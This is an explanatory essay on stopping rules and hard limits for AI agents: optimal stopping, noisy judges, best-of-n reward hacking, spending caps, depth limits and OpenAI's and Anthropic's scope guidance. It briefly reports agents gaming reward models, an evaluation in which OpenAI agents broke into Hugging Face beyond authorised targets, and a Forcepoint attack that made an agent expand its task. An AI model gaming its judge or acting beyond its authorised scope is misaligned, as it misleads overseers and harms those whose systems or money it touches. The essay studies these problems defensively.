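Under the rewritten brief, the agent keeps the first version of each message that passes. That suits most of the 30 contexts, but the company may want several attempts at the English message sent to individuals by email or text, which 48,000 people read each year. If it allows more than one attempt, the agent needs a rule for stopping, because a better wording is always possible. All figures for the greeting are again invented or calculated from invented ones.

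### The stopping score

Simon's house seller set a minimum price without working out the best one. *Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970) shows how to calculate such a minimum for a worker looking for a job. Offers arrive one at a time, each further offer costs the worker something, and the worker knows the distribution of wages for people with the same skills. The best policy is to take the first offer that reaches a critical value. At that value, the cost of one more offer equals the improvement the worker can expect from it.

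Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended the calculation to sources that differ in cost and likely reward, and let the searcher go back to earlier finds. An agent can do this too, since its old drafts stay on file. If *c* is the cost of one more variant and *X* is the score it will turn out to have, the stopping score *s* is the solution of

*c* = the average value of max(*X* − *s*, 0).

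Only the part of *X* above *s* counts, because the agent keeps the draft it already has if the new one is worse.

Suppose the greetings' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds fall between 40 and 60. Each variant costs half a point. To get that figure, the company has to put quality and money on one scale. If it would pay 10 cents for a one-point improvement, and a variant costs 5 cents to write and check, the cost is half a point. For a bell curve the equation becomes

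0.5 = 10 × [φ(*t*) − *t* × (1 − Φ(*t*))], where *t* = (*s* − 50)/10.

Here φ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*, and Φ(*t*) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *t*. The solution is *t* ≈ 1.256, which gives a stopping score of about 62.6. The table shows why the agent should stop there. The average improvement counts a variant that isn't better as zero.

| Best score so far | Chance that the next variant is better | Average improvement from one more | Worth half a point? |
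|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 31% | 1.98 | Yes |
| 60 | 16% | 0.83 | Yes |
| 62.6 | 10% | 0.50 | Just |
| 65 | 7% | 0.29 | No |
| 70 | 2% | 0.08 | No |

McCall also gives the expected length of the search as 1/*P* offers, where *P* is the chance that each offer is good enough. Here *P* is about 0.105, so the agent needs about 9.6 variants on average. The variant it keeps scores 67.3 on average, or 62.6 after the deduction for making the variants.

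The stopping score is higher when we subtract fewer points for each variant. If we subtract a tenth of a point per variant, the stopping score is 69.4, which takes about 38 variants to reach. If we subtract nothing, there is no stopping score, because a bell curve has no highest value and another variant could always score higher. Bostrom's paperclip counter never stops for the same reason.

A point of quality is also worth more when 48,000 people see the message, so a smaller improvement justifies spending the same 5 cents on another variant. For the Italian message, which two large companies a year will see, even a second draft may cost more than it is worth. McCall likewise found that some workers do best not to search for a job at all.

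### Falling returns

The best of 10 variants has an expected score of about 65, the best of 100 about 75, and the best of 1,000 about 82. Making 1,000 variants instead of 10 therefore raises the expected best score by about 17 points, while deducting 495 points for the 990 extra variants.

The slowdown also happens when scores don't follow a bell curve. If the variants are independent and no two scores tie, an agent that has written *n* variants must write another *n* to have an even chance of beating its best, because the best of all 2*n* is equally likely to be in the first half or the second.

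When an agent has more than one way of producing variants, Weitzman's model can favor trying the riskier one first. In his example, a company can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper, faster and safer, and saves more on average, yet the company should try omega first, because a success ends the search and a failure leaves alpha available. The advantage is small, with an expected value of 56.3 for starting with omega and 55.9 for starting with alpha. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can discard its failures, so an odd idea for a greeting can be worth trying before another polite rewording.

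Weitzman lists what his model leaves out, including new opportunities that appear during the search and learning from earlier results. An agent can use the formula to estimate the value of another draft of one message, but not to decide whether to add a context, because that would be a new opportunity.

### When nobody knows the distribution

The 62.6 threshold depends on knowing the mean and the spread, and a wrong guess can greatly reduce the value of the result. McCall showed that workers who overestimate the wages on offer search for too long. Suppose the greetings average 40 instead of 50, but the agent still waits for 62.6. It will need about 83 variants on average, and the final message will be worth about 25 points after deducting points for the effort of making them. With the correct distribution, the agent would have stopped at 52.6, and the result would also have been worth 52.6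 points after the deduction.

In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) estimated the distribution of scores during the run. Their program generates a minimum number of answers, fits a curve to the upper half of the scores, and uses it to set a stopping score. It sets this score on the high side while it has few answers, then updates it after each new one. They tested the program on 200 prompts with four small language models and two reward models, which are models trained to score answers. To reach the same quality, the adaptive rule needed 15 to 35% fewer answers than a fixed number per prompt, and the savings were largest for the strictest targets.

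These are real savings for anyone who already generates dozens of answers. But "quality" here means the reward model's score, and a high-scoring answer isn't necessarily good.

### The winner is worse than it looks

The calculations so far assume that the judge (the person or model that scores each variant) makes no errors. A real judge does make errors, and the variant with the highest score tends to be one that the judge scored too high. Suppose the errors average zero but vary as much as real quality does, with a standard deviation of 10.

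| Variants | Best variant, exact judge | Highest score, noisy judge | What that variant is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.4 | 71.8 | 60.9 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 85.5 | 67.7 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 72.9 |

The highest-scoring of 100 variants scores about 85, but its true quality averages about 68. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the gap as (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ. Here *h*², the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, is one half. The standard deviation of the noisy scores, σ, is 14.1, and κ, the number of standard deviations between the average and the highest of 100 scores, is about 2.5. The gap is therefore 17.7 points.

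Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem in business decisions, where managers pick the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. In their simplest illustration, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulated figures, but the disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

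They recommend adjusting each estimate for its unreliability before acting on it. In the greeting example, every score moves halfway back to 50, so 85 becomes about 68. The ranking stays the same because every score moves by the same proportion, but the company no longer expects an 85. With this judge, the agent should now stop once a variant's raw score reaches about 65.3, which takes about 7.2 variants on average. The result is then worth 57.7 after costs, compared with 62.6 for an exact judge.

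A loop that keeps any revision with a better score can also fail in a worse way, by accepting harmful changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* covers the case where a change does harm and the measurement noise is as large as the harm. Say each revision makes the greeting 5 points worse and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 5. About one revision in six will still look like an improvement. Those revisions will appear 2.6 points better on average, so the log will show steady progress while the greeting gets worse.

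### When more candidates lower quality

Best-of-*n* is AI developers' name for generating *n* answers and returning the one with the highest score. In the table above, the message kept improving with more variants, but its quality rose more slowly than the scores. Quality falls only if the judge makes a different kind of error.

Suppose the judge scores every greeting exactly right, with one exception. One greeting in 200 contains a gushing claim about the product, and the judge gives that greeting 100 although it is worth 30. Ten variants have a 5% chance of including such a greeting, so the winner is worth about 64 on average. With 100 variants, the chance is 39% and the average drops to 57. With 1,000, the chance is 99%, so the company almost always gets the bad greeting and the average is 30. The average is highest with a little over 20 variants.

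*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the failure as true quality declining past some point while the judge's score keeps rising. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out which errors in the judge's scores can cause it. Independent errors that follow a bell curve never cause it, however many candidates there are. If huge errors are common enough, the highest-scoring candidate eventually becomes no better than a random pick as more are added. If the errors are largest on the worst answers, the winner can be worse than a random pick, as with the gushing greeting.

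A judge's average accuracy can hide faults that determine which candidate wins. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a fault confined to that 1% barely affects the average.

Gui and colleagues then looked for the failure in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations, the answers scored in the top eighth were worse than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. One reward model did best when choosing between two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others reduced accuracy with only two candidates to choose from, and the largest loss was 17.1 points. The failure is therefore possible with real reward models but was rare in this data. However, all the tasks had checkable answers, unlike a task such as writing a greeting.

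A more common problem may be a judge that can't tell good candidates apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation across all answers was 0.47, which many teams would accept. But choosing by GPT-5's scores captured only 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Much of the correlation came from recognising which prompts tended to get good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. A judge could similarly be right to score the Portuguese greetings below the English ones, yet be poor at picking the best Portuguese greeting.

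The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the comparisons were ties. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the choice easier. The advantage was also less consistent in stricter tests with four answers. For a handful of greetings, comparing two at a time still looks better than scoring each one out of 100.

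Other remedies change how the program uses the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers, for which the judge is least reliable. It reports that quality then kept improving with more candidates, whereas with ordinary best-of-*n* it rose and then fell. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same drift towards overrated candidates in models that control robots. Choosing at random from the high scorers instead of always taking the top one helped only modestly, and no single degree of randomness worked best for every type of error.

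### When many attempts do pay

If a reliable verifier can check the work, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs or a good set of tests for code, the agent can stop at the first attempt that passes instead of choosing among attempts by score. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500.

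Weitzman's formula also applies when each attempt either succeeds or fails. Another attempt is worth making as long as the reward exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At 50 cents an attempt and a 1% chance, that threshold is $50. A proof worth $200 would justify hundreds of attempts, and a run of failures wouldn't change the decision if the 1% were known for certain. In practice the 1% is a guess, and 500 failures would be a strong reason to lower it.

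Evidence from mathematics shows that generating many answers can help even when the verifier is good but fallible. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition-style problems. With one reward model, accuracy was highest when the program chose among all 256. With another, it peaked at 64, and the small decline after that could have been chance. The first result shows only that 256 was not too many for that reward model, and Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

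In the code trials that failed, a model scored the programs, and the correctness data showed that it had chosen badly. These failures don't contradict the case for making many attempts at a program, but they suggest that running the tests is a better way to choose among the attempts than asking a model which one looks right.

Tests can also be too weak for the number of attempts. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 solves a hard problem, and one wrong program in 1,000 passes the tests. Then about ten of every eleven programs that pass will be wrong. Harder problems need stricter tests before thousands of attempts make sense. For the greeting, this approach works only for the parts a program can check, such as fitting a required phrase into 120 characters.

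### Knowing when to stop asking

An agent may also have to decide whether it knows enough to start writing. *CaRT* (Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination; Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to make that decision.

In one of their tasks, medical diagnosis, a model playing a doctor questioned a simulated patient. After each answer, a separate model tried to diagnose the illness from the conversation so far. This let Liu and colleagues find conversations in which a single answer raised the success rate by at least 50%. They labelled the moment after that answer "terminate". Then they replaced the last question with a less useful one, so that the success rate fell below 30%, and labelled the altered conversation "continue". The two versions differ in only one exchange and are almost the same length, so a model can't learn to tell them apart by length. GPT-4o then wrote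 a reason for each decision, and a small model learned from the conversations, reasons and labels.

In tests on new cases, the trained model stopped at better moments than the original model or one given ordinary training examples. It also beat a rule that always stops after a fixed number of questions equal to the model's average. The original model rarely stopped, no matter what it had found out. The model given ordinary training examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, regardless of the content. On 200 skin conditions, a speciality outside the training data, the trained model's advantage was smaller, but the other two models did worse than the fixed-number rule.

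The second task was to decide when to stop reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The trained model solved more of them with less text than the comparison models.

The written reasons had a mixed effect. When Liu and colleagues asked models to classify paired conversations as ready or not ready to stop, the original model was right 57% of the time. A model trained on pairs without reasons was right 85% of the time, and the full version, trained with reasons, only 66%. The researchers suspect the model trained without reasons had overfit to familiar cases. The reasons did make stopping decisions steadier over a conversation. All the trained models were small, and the patients were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how today's largest agents would behave.

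Gathering information can change what a correct message says, which making more variants can't do. A tenth greeting draws on the same facts as the first nine, and if it is bad, the agent still has the others. A tenth question may be useless, or it may reveal that students get a discount, which the message then has to reflect. Information can also do harm, since Liu and colleagues note that irrelevant details in the working text can mislead a model. The welcome-message agent should therefore get the missing facts before comparing drafts.

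Training like this needs a way to measure success after every step. Diagnosis and mathematics have correct answers, but the company has no such measure for a warm greeting.

### Rules for when there is no distribution

Most companies will never know the mean and spread of their greetings' scores, but they can still give the agent a simple rule. This table uses the invented bell curve to show how many points two such rules would lose compared with using the stopping score. It assumes an exact judge and again subtracts half a point for each variant.

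| Rule | Average number of variants | Average score of the result | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 62.6 | 9.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| Always make ten | 10 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| Stop after five in a row without improvement | 9.8 | 65.0 | 60.1 |
| Keep the first | 1 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

A fixed number of variants is the easiest limit to write into a brief and the hardest for an agent to misread. Ten is the best fixed number for this example, and it comes within about two points of the ideal rule. Its weakness is that it treats every run alike. In one run in ten, the first draft is already good enough to keep, but the agent still writes nine more for little gain. In 18% of runs, the agent stops after ten even though none has reached 60.

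A patience rule ends the work after *k* variants in a row fail to beat the best so far. It does slightly worse than the fixed number here because, when variants are independent, how long ago the best one came is unrelated to how good it is.

A patience rule makes more sense when each version builds on the last, because progress can then run out. Tian's *Can Claude Code in a loop improve a production enterprise AI agent* describes three automated optimisers that repeatedly adjusted a company's agent and raised its precision, the share of its positive results that were correct, from 0.734 to between 0.818 and 0.877. Their combined computing budget was tens of thousands of dollars, yet all three found their best version very early. A patience rule would have saved much of that money, though the comparison isn't neutral, because Tian works on a rival way of improving agents.

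Choosing *k* means guessing how long a run of variants without improvement can last before a better one appears. With *k* = 1, Woolf would have stopped just before the fastest program of his first series. If the judge's scores are noisy, a lucky 85 for an early draft can make every later draft look like a failure and end the run too early. A lucky score late in the run restarts the count and prolongs it.

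The company can also set a minimum useful gain. The agent then writes variants in batches of five and stops when a batch raises the best score by less than that minimum. In the example, the second batch adds 3.8 points on average, the third 2.0 and the fourth 1.3, while each batch costs the equivalent of 2.5 points. A minimum of 2.5 points would therefore usually end the work after two or three batches.

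This rule stops an agent too early when small gains add up. An agent that improves one draft by 1.5 points per batch would stop after the first batch and miss a gain of 15 points over ten batches. The rule also needs a judge that can detect the minimum gain. With the noisy judge from earlier, a new greeting that is as good as the old one has a 44% chance of appearing at least two points better.

For the English message, I'd set a fixed limit of ten drafts and let the agent stop early only if a person likes a draft enough to keep it. I'd then have that person compare the winning draft with the first one that passed, without knowing which is which. If the winner isn't noticeably better, the company has learned that one draft is enough for the next campaign.

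## Setting hard limits on turns, money, time and sub-tasks

The limit of three failed attempts per message is just a sentence in the brief, so it works only if the agent obeys it. A hard limit is a number that ordinary software enforces from outside the model. The software counts turns or dollars, for example, and doesn't run the next step once the count reaches the limit. In August 2026, Microsoft described a system of this kind called TokenOps, which keeps models out of the enforcement entirely so that an agent can't overrule its own limit.

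The six main kinds of limit each count something different, so each leaves a different kind of growth unchecked. All figures for the welcome message are again invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Limit | What enforces it | Growth it contains | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | The runtime counts passes through the loop | An agent that keeps revising or retrying | Expensive turns, and sub-agents with their own counts |
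| Token or spending cap | A program adds up the cost of every call to the model | Any growth that costs money | Useless work that stays under the cap |
| Deadline | A clock in the runtime | Waiting, and runs that everyone has forgotten | Many agents spending at once |
| Maximum depth | The runtime refuses to start sub-agents below a set level | Sub-tasks that create further sub-tasks | Any number of sub-agents on one level |
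| Maximum number of sub-agents | A counter shared by the whole run | Splitting the task too widely | Long runs by each sub-agent |
| Automatic halt | A program that monitors how fast new sub-tasks appear | Sudden multiplication | Slow, steady growth |

A deadline is a poor substitute for a spending cap. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent that made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour as it repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted record. The calls cost about $50,000 in total. At a little over $3 a call, a $50 cap would have ended the run after about 15 calls, while a one-hour deadline would have made no difference. The account is third-hand, as Churchill cites press coverage of a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, and it describes an agent repeating a task rather than expanding it.

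An agent waiting for a translation service that never replies uses no turns or tokens, so only a deadline will end its run. Eilon Cohen, quoted in a blog post by the security company ReversingLabs, recommends timeouts alongside session budgets and limits on steps and tool calls.

### Why later turns cost more

A turn cap doesn't fix the price of a run, because later turns usually cost more than early ones. The cost of a run is the sum, over all its calls to the model, of

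input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

The agent sends the model its whole working text on each turn, so the input grows throughout the run. Suppose the welcome-message agent starts with 2,000 tokens, each turn adds 1,000, and the provider charges $2 per million input tokens. The table leaves out output costs.

| Turns | Tokens read on the last turn | Tokens read in total | Input cost |
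|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 | $0.13 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 | $0.46 |
| 50 | 51,000 | 1,325,000 | $2.65 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 5,150,000 | $10.30 |

Ten times as many turns cost 79 times as much. Real bills may rise more slowly, because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and some runtimes shorten the history when it gets long.

OWASP (2026), a community project that publishes software security guidance, gives a steeper example in its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. A turn costs roughly $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100, according to figures quoted by the security news site SC Media. If the cost rose in a straight line, the 100 turns would cost about $25, compared with $0.10 if every turn cost the same as the first. For the input to grow that fast, each turn would have to add about five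 times as much text as the first turn contained. That could happen to an agent that reads long web pages, but probably not to one writing short greetings. OWASP argues that no single request looks excessive, so a limit on individual requests never takes effect.

Splitting the job can avoid much of this growth. If the 30 messages take three turns each, an agent reads about 4.2 million tokens in one run of 90 turns. With a separate run for each message, the total is only 270,000, because the agent doesn't have to reread the other messages. But it also can't see the wording from other runs, so the messages may differ in tone.

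### One budget for the whole run

Companies often set a monthly spending cap on an account. Microsoft argues that such a cap can't stop a runaway agent, because the total is known only after the run has overspent. Some providers may update the total sooner, but even a monthly cap that took effect instantly would let one bad run use up the whole month's allowance.

Automatic top-ups remove the limit. Albergotti's account bought more credit $5 at a time. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive named Jenkins had a prepaid token wallet that added $1,000 each time it ran out, and that he didn't think about the top-ups until he saw the total.

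A cap on each run is more useful, but only if all the agents in the run share it. In Microsoft's test system, one agent did research and another summarised its findings. The run had a $2 cap, but each agent counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4. Fifty sub-agents counting this way could spend $100. Microsoft fixed the problem by having both agents use one shared record of spending.

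A run can also exceed its spending cap on the last call. For example, a run that has spent $1.95 of its $2 might make another call that costs 20 cents. TokenOps calculates the most the next call could cost and, if the remaining money won't cover it, shortens the permitted output or stops the run. When agents run on separate machines, a strict limit requires checking the shared record before every call, which slows the run. By default, TokenOps checks a local copy and updates the shared record just after the call, so several simultaneous calls could still exceed the cap.

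According to Microsoft's comparison of its own tool with others, LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare's AI Gateway attach budgets to units such as a project, user, team or access key. A single budget may therefore miss some of the spending in a run that uses several keys, though a LiteLLM team budget can cover the whole run if every call uses the team's key. The start-up Portal26 sells software that sets budgets for individual agents, workflows or whole organisations. The software slows agents that approach a cap and can pause or end those that exceed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Portal26 launches Agentic Token Controls to cap runaway AI agent spend* (2026).

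Anthropic's Claude Code has commands that show how many turns and tokens a goal-based loop has used, and how many tokens each agent in a larger workflow has used. Users can stop any of these agents by hand, but the displays help only if someone is watching them.

### How deep and how wide

If every task creates two more, a depth limit of 3 allows 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 tasks, counting the first task as level 0. A limit of 10 allows 2,047. When each task creates *b* others and the depth limit is *d*, the total is

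1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*.

Each extra level of depth roughly doubles the total number of tasks if every task creates two new ones. With five new ones, the total grows about fivefold per level, and a depth limit of 3 already allows 156 tasks.

An agent could divide the original welcome-message brief by starting one sub-agent for each language. Each of those could start five more, one for each type of customer, and the splitting could continue through channels, screen sizes and tones. A depth limit of 5 would allow all 2,077 agents (1 + 6 + 30 + 120 + 480 + 1,440). A limit of 2 would allow only 37, but each of the 30 agents on the lowest level could still write 48 messages itself, so the lower limit reduces the number of agents without shortening the list of contexts.

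A depth limit doesn't restrict how many sub-agents an agent can start at one level. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a question among sub-agents, which search in parallel. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple queries and searched the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Because the lead agent starts the sub-agents, those 50 could all be on one level, and a depth limit of 1 would have allowed them.

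When Anthropic's developers watched simulated runs step by step, they saw agents keep working after they had enough results. They also traced duplicated work to vague instructions. When asked to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Anthropic concluded that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task deserves, and put explicit rules in the lead agent's prompt. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might get 2 to 4 sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, or at most 60 calls in total. Complex research might get more than 10 sub-agents with clearly divided responsibilities, and the rule sets no upper limit. Anthropic reports that the rules help prevent agents from putting too much effort into simple queries, but gives no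 before-and-after figures. The model may misapply these rules, so a runtime still needs its own maximum.

That maximum should count every sub-agent the run starts. A limit of ten agents at a time only makes the rest wait, so the run could still work through 2,000 of them in batches.

### Halting when sub-tasks multiply

An automatic halt, often called a circuit breaker, can stop a run when tasks multiply too fast for a person to catch. Suppose each task takes a minute and then creates two more. By minute ten, 2,047 tasks have started, so a person who checks once an hour would be far too late. A rule that halts the run when it has more than 20 sub-tasks would stop it at minute four.

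That simple rule would also halt a healthy run that starts 30 sub-agents at once for the 30 listed contexts. A better rule allows the planned split and then compares the number of new sub-tasks with the number finished. If the last 20 finished tasks created more than 20 new ones, *m* in the task-creation formula has risen above 1, and the program halts the run.

Forcepoint, a data security company, demonstrated this kind of halt in September 2026. SC Media reports that a research agent with no depth limit or call budget made 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of $10. An agent with both limits and a circuit breaker made one call, costing $0.02.

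Forcepoint built the simulated information source to keep expanding the task. Each lookup returned an inflated list of related topics, and the agent had instructions to investigate related items. Forcepoint also chose the ceiling of 500 calls and the price of two cents a call, which together produce the $10 figure. The company sells security products and had not yet seen a real case of this attack. The protected agent had three controls, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the circuit breaker, and the reported figures don't show whether either agent answered the question.

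This could plausibly happen without an attacker. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports Forcepoint's warning that a badly configured automation or a long session is enough to run up costs. An agent looking for advice on greetings could follow "related articles" links on an ordinary website in the same way.

OWASP classes the problem as unbounded consumption, an application's lack of proper controls on its resource use. According to SC Media, this risk rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list to sixth in 2026. OWASP tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents for the new edition. The category also includes attackers who run up a victim's bill and rivals who copy a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, so its rise doesn't measure how often agents expand their own tasks.

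Halting a legitimate run can do harm. TokenOps first tries to correct the run, for example by inserting a message when an agent keeps repeating the same action with the same result. If that fails, it halts the run and blocks further calls until a person resumes it. Somebody has to be responsible for that decision, but only 46% of the organisations in Cognizant's survey had defined when a person steps in for most of their workflows.

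### Warning the agent before the money runs out

If an agent reaches a cap without warning, work that was almost ready can be lost. To warn the agent, the runtime can add the remaining budget to its working text. For example, once the welcome-message agent has spent 80% of its money, the runtime could tell it to finish the current message, save it and report which contexts are left.

TokenOps works in a similar way. When a run has spent about 80% of its budget, TokenOps can switch it to a cheaper model and insert the instruction "answer from what you have". In one test, Microsoft gave a research agent search results with missing text and hidden prices, so that it kept searching for information it couldn't get. The agent first received a warning, then a limit on the length of its next reply, and the run was halted when it reached its cap.

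Microsoft also compared runs under TokenOps with runs under no controls, using 27 scored trials. The average cost fell from $0.068 to $0.014 a run, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft was testing its own system, and the controls are designed to keep runs within the cap. Several controls were available at once, so the trials don't show how much the warning contributed.

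A warning is only text for the model to read, so the agent may ignore it or treat the budget as an amount to use up. The hard cap therefore has to stay in force even when the agent gets warnings.

### Choosing the number

Anthropic recommends trying a small part of the work before a large run, because some of its workflows can start hundreds of agents. The welcome-message company could start with six of its 30 contexts, one in each language, including some that look difficult.

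Suppose the agent writes nine drafts at 5 cents each, including the checks. Five messages pass, and the sixth fails three times. The cost per accepted message is the useful figure because it includes the money spent on the failure. Here it is 45 cents divided by five, or 9 cents, so 30 accepted messages would cost $2.70.

The cap should be higher than that, because six contexts are a small sample. The rewritten brief allows at most 90 drafts. At 5 cents each, they would cost $4.50, which is a sensible cap. If the agent reaches it with fewer than 90 drafts, either the drafts cost more than they did in the pilot or the agent has been doing other work.

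The pilot's runs have to be about as long as those in the full job. With the earlier figures for text growth, a single run that writes five messages in 15 turns reads 27,000 tokens per message, while one that writes all 30 in 90 turns reads 139,500, about five times as many. A company that multiplied the pilot's cost by six would therefore set the cap far too low. Giving each message its own short run, in both the pilot and the full job, keeps the cost per message roughly steady.

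The order of the work matters as much as the size of the cap. If the agent drafts all 30 messages before checking any, a cap that takes effect during the drafting leaves the company with no accepted messages. The agent should finish, check and save each message before starting the next. Under the company's existing rule, a user without a message for their context gets the nearest one in their language, so the agent can begin with one widely usable message in each of the six languages, for about 54 cents. Every listed user then has something to read, and the remaining $3.96 pays for better-fitting versions.

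### What a cap can't do

A cap ends the run but doesn't ensure that the result is good. Microsoft notes that a cost cap doesn't detect wrong answers, and cites a study of multi-agent systems in which more than half of the failures were specification or verification problems. For example, a spending limit won't catch an agent that spends $1 on 30 messages promising a discount the company doesn't offer.

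A low cap can also prevent useful work. In Anthropic's analysis of a test in which agents look for obscure facts online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. On Anthropic's own research test, a lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, but multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. These results come from 2025 models and research tasks, where more searching can reveal new facts. Extra tokens would improve a welcome message much less. In Anthropic's tests, moving to a newer model also raised performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

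Lowering a spending cap can raise the cost of each finished result. Suppose half of all runs need $1 and the other half need $3. With a $3 cap, ten runs cost $20 and all finish, so each result costs $2. With a $2 cap, ten runs cost $15, but five stop unfinished, so each finished result costs $3.

When a run reaches its cap, the company can use the log to help decide whether to pay for more. If the agent has been completing listed messages at a steady rate, a higher cap will probably let it finish the rest. If the number of open items has been growing instead, the company should change the brief before it restarts the run.

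## What the agent should do when nobody has set an end

Most people who use an agent won't write acceptance tests, a list of contexts or a budget. They will type something like the welcome-message brief and leave the agent to work unattended, so the agent has to set the end itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of how they want their models to handle such requests. All figures for the welcome message are again invented or calculated from invented ones.

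### What the two companies want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, allows an agent to work alone only within an agreed "scope of autonomy". Neither users nor developers can switch this rule off. The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change along the way, and when it must pause and ask. A product's design can fix the scope in advance, or the agent can propose one for the user to confirm.

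OpenAI suggests keeping the scope as a record with named fields, so that software can check and enforce it. For the welcome message, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Read the app's settings, write one text file |
| Latest time | Ten minutes after the start |
| Maximum cost | $1 |
| Tool constraints | No sending, no publishing |
| Additional details | One message in each language the app supports |

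OpenAI's sample record has no field for what counts as finished, so a definition of a finished message would have to go in the free-text field at the bottom.

Users rarely supply all of this. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London but doesn't give a budget. The assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the bookings, then asks whether to go ahead, so the user only has to correct what is wrong.

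Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. The agent may start sub-agents only if its instructions explicitly allow it. Any sub-agents must keep to the same scope and stop if later told to.

If a wider scope would give much better results, the agent should tell the user and ask for approval. OpenAI makes no exception for steps that seem to be in the user's best interest, as a tone-of-voice guide could. It also counts generating tokens as a possible side effect, because this can use up the user's time and money. By that standard, writing another thousand greetings can be a side effect even if they never leave the agent's folder.

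OpenAI added the scope rule in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list three later updates to the Model Spec, the latest from August 2026. None of the described changes concerns this rule, though each update also included small edits that OpenAI didn't itemise.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on the model's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. While fixing one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them.

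Taken literally, the "happy" request produces too little, while the welcome-message brief produces 1,440 messages. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require, but the phrase "every user in every context" arguably does require all 1,440. OpenAI also tells its models to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. That rule is more useful here, because few people who ask for a welcome message want to read a thousand of them.

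Both companies also want to limit how often agents ask questions. Anthropic wants its models to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but considers unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks a fault. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can get them into the habit of approving everything.

### How far the models comply

These documents state intentions, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports how closely OpenAI's models followed the Model Spec in 596 short test conversations, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The tests cover only text conversations, and OpenAI measures agents' behaviour separately, so these figures don't show how often an agent stays within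 its scope.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a more relevant test of whether models go beyond the intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It based the test on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised targets in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

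The test measures unauthorised action, not task expansion, so an agent could pass it and still write 1,440 greetings. OpenAI was about to sell the product it tested, and a score of zero on one test doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

### Five steps for the welcome message

The agent can turn the two companies' guidance into a short procedure.

1. Choose a bounded reading of the brief and state it. The agent looks up the app's languages, finds six, and decides to write one message in each that any customer can receive.
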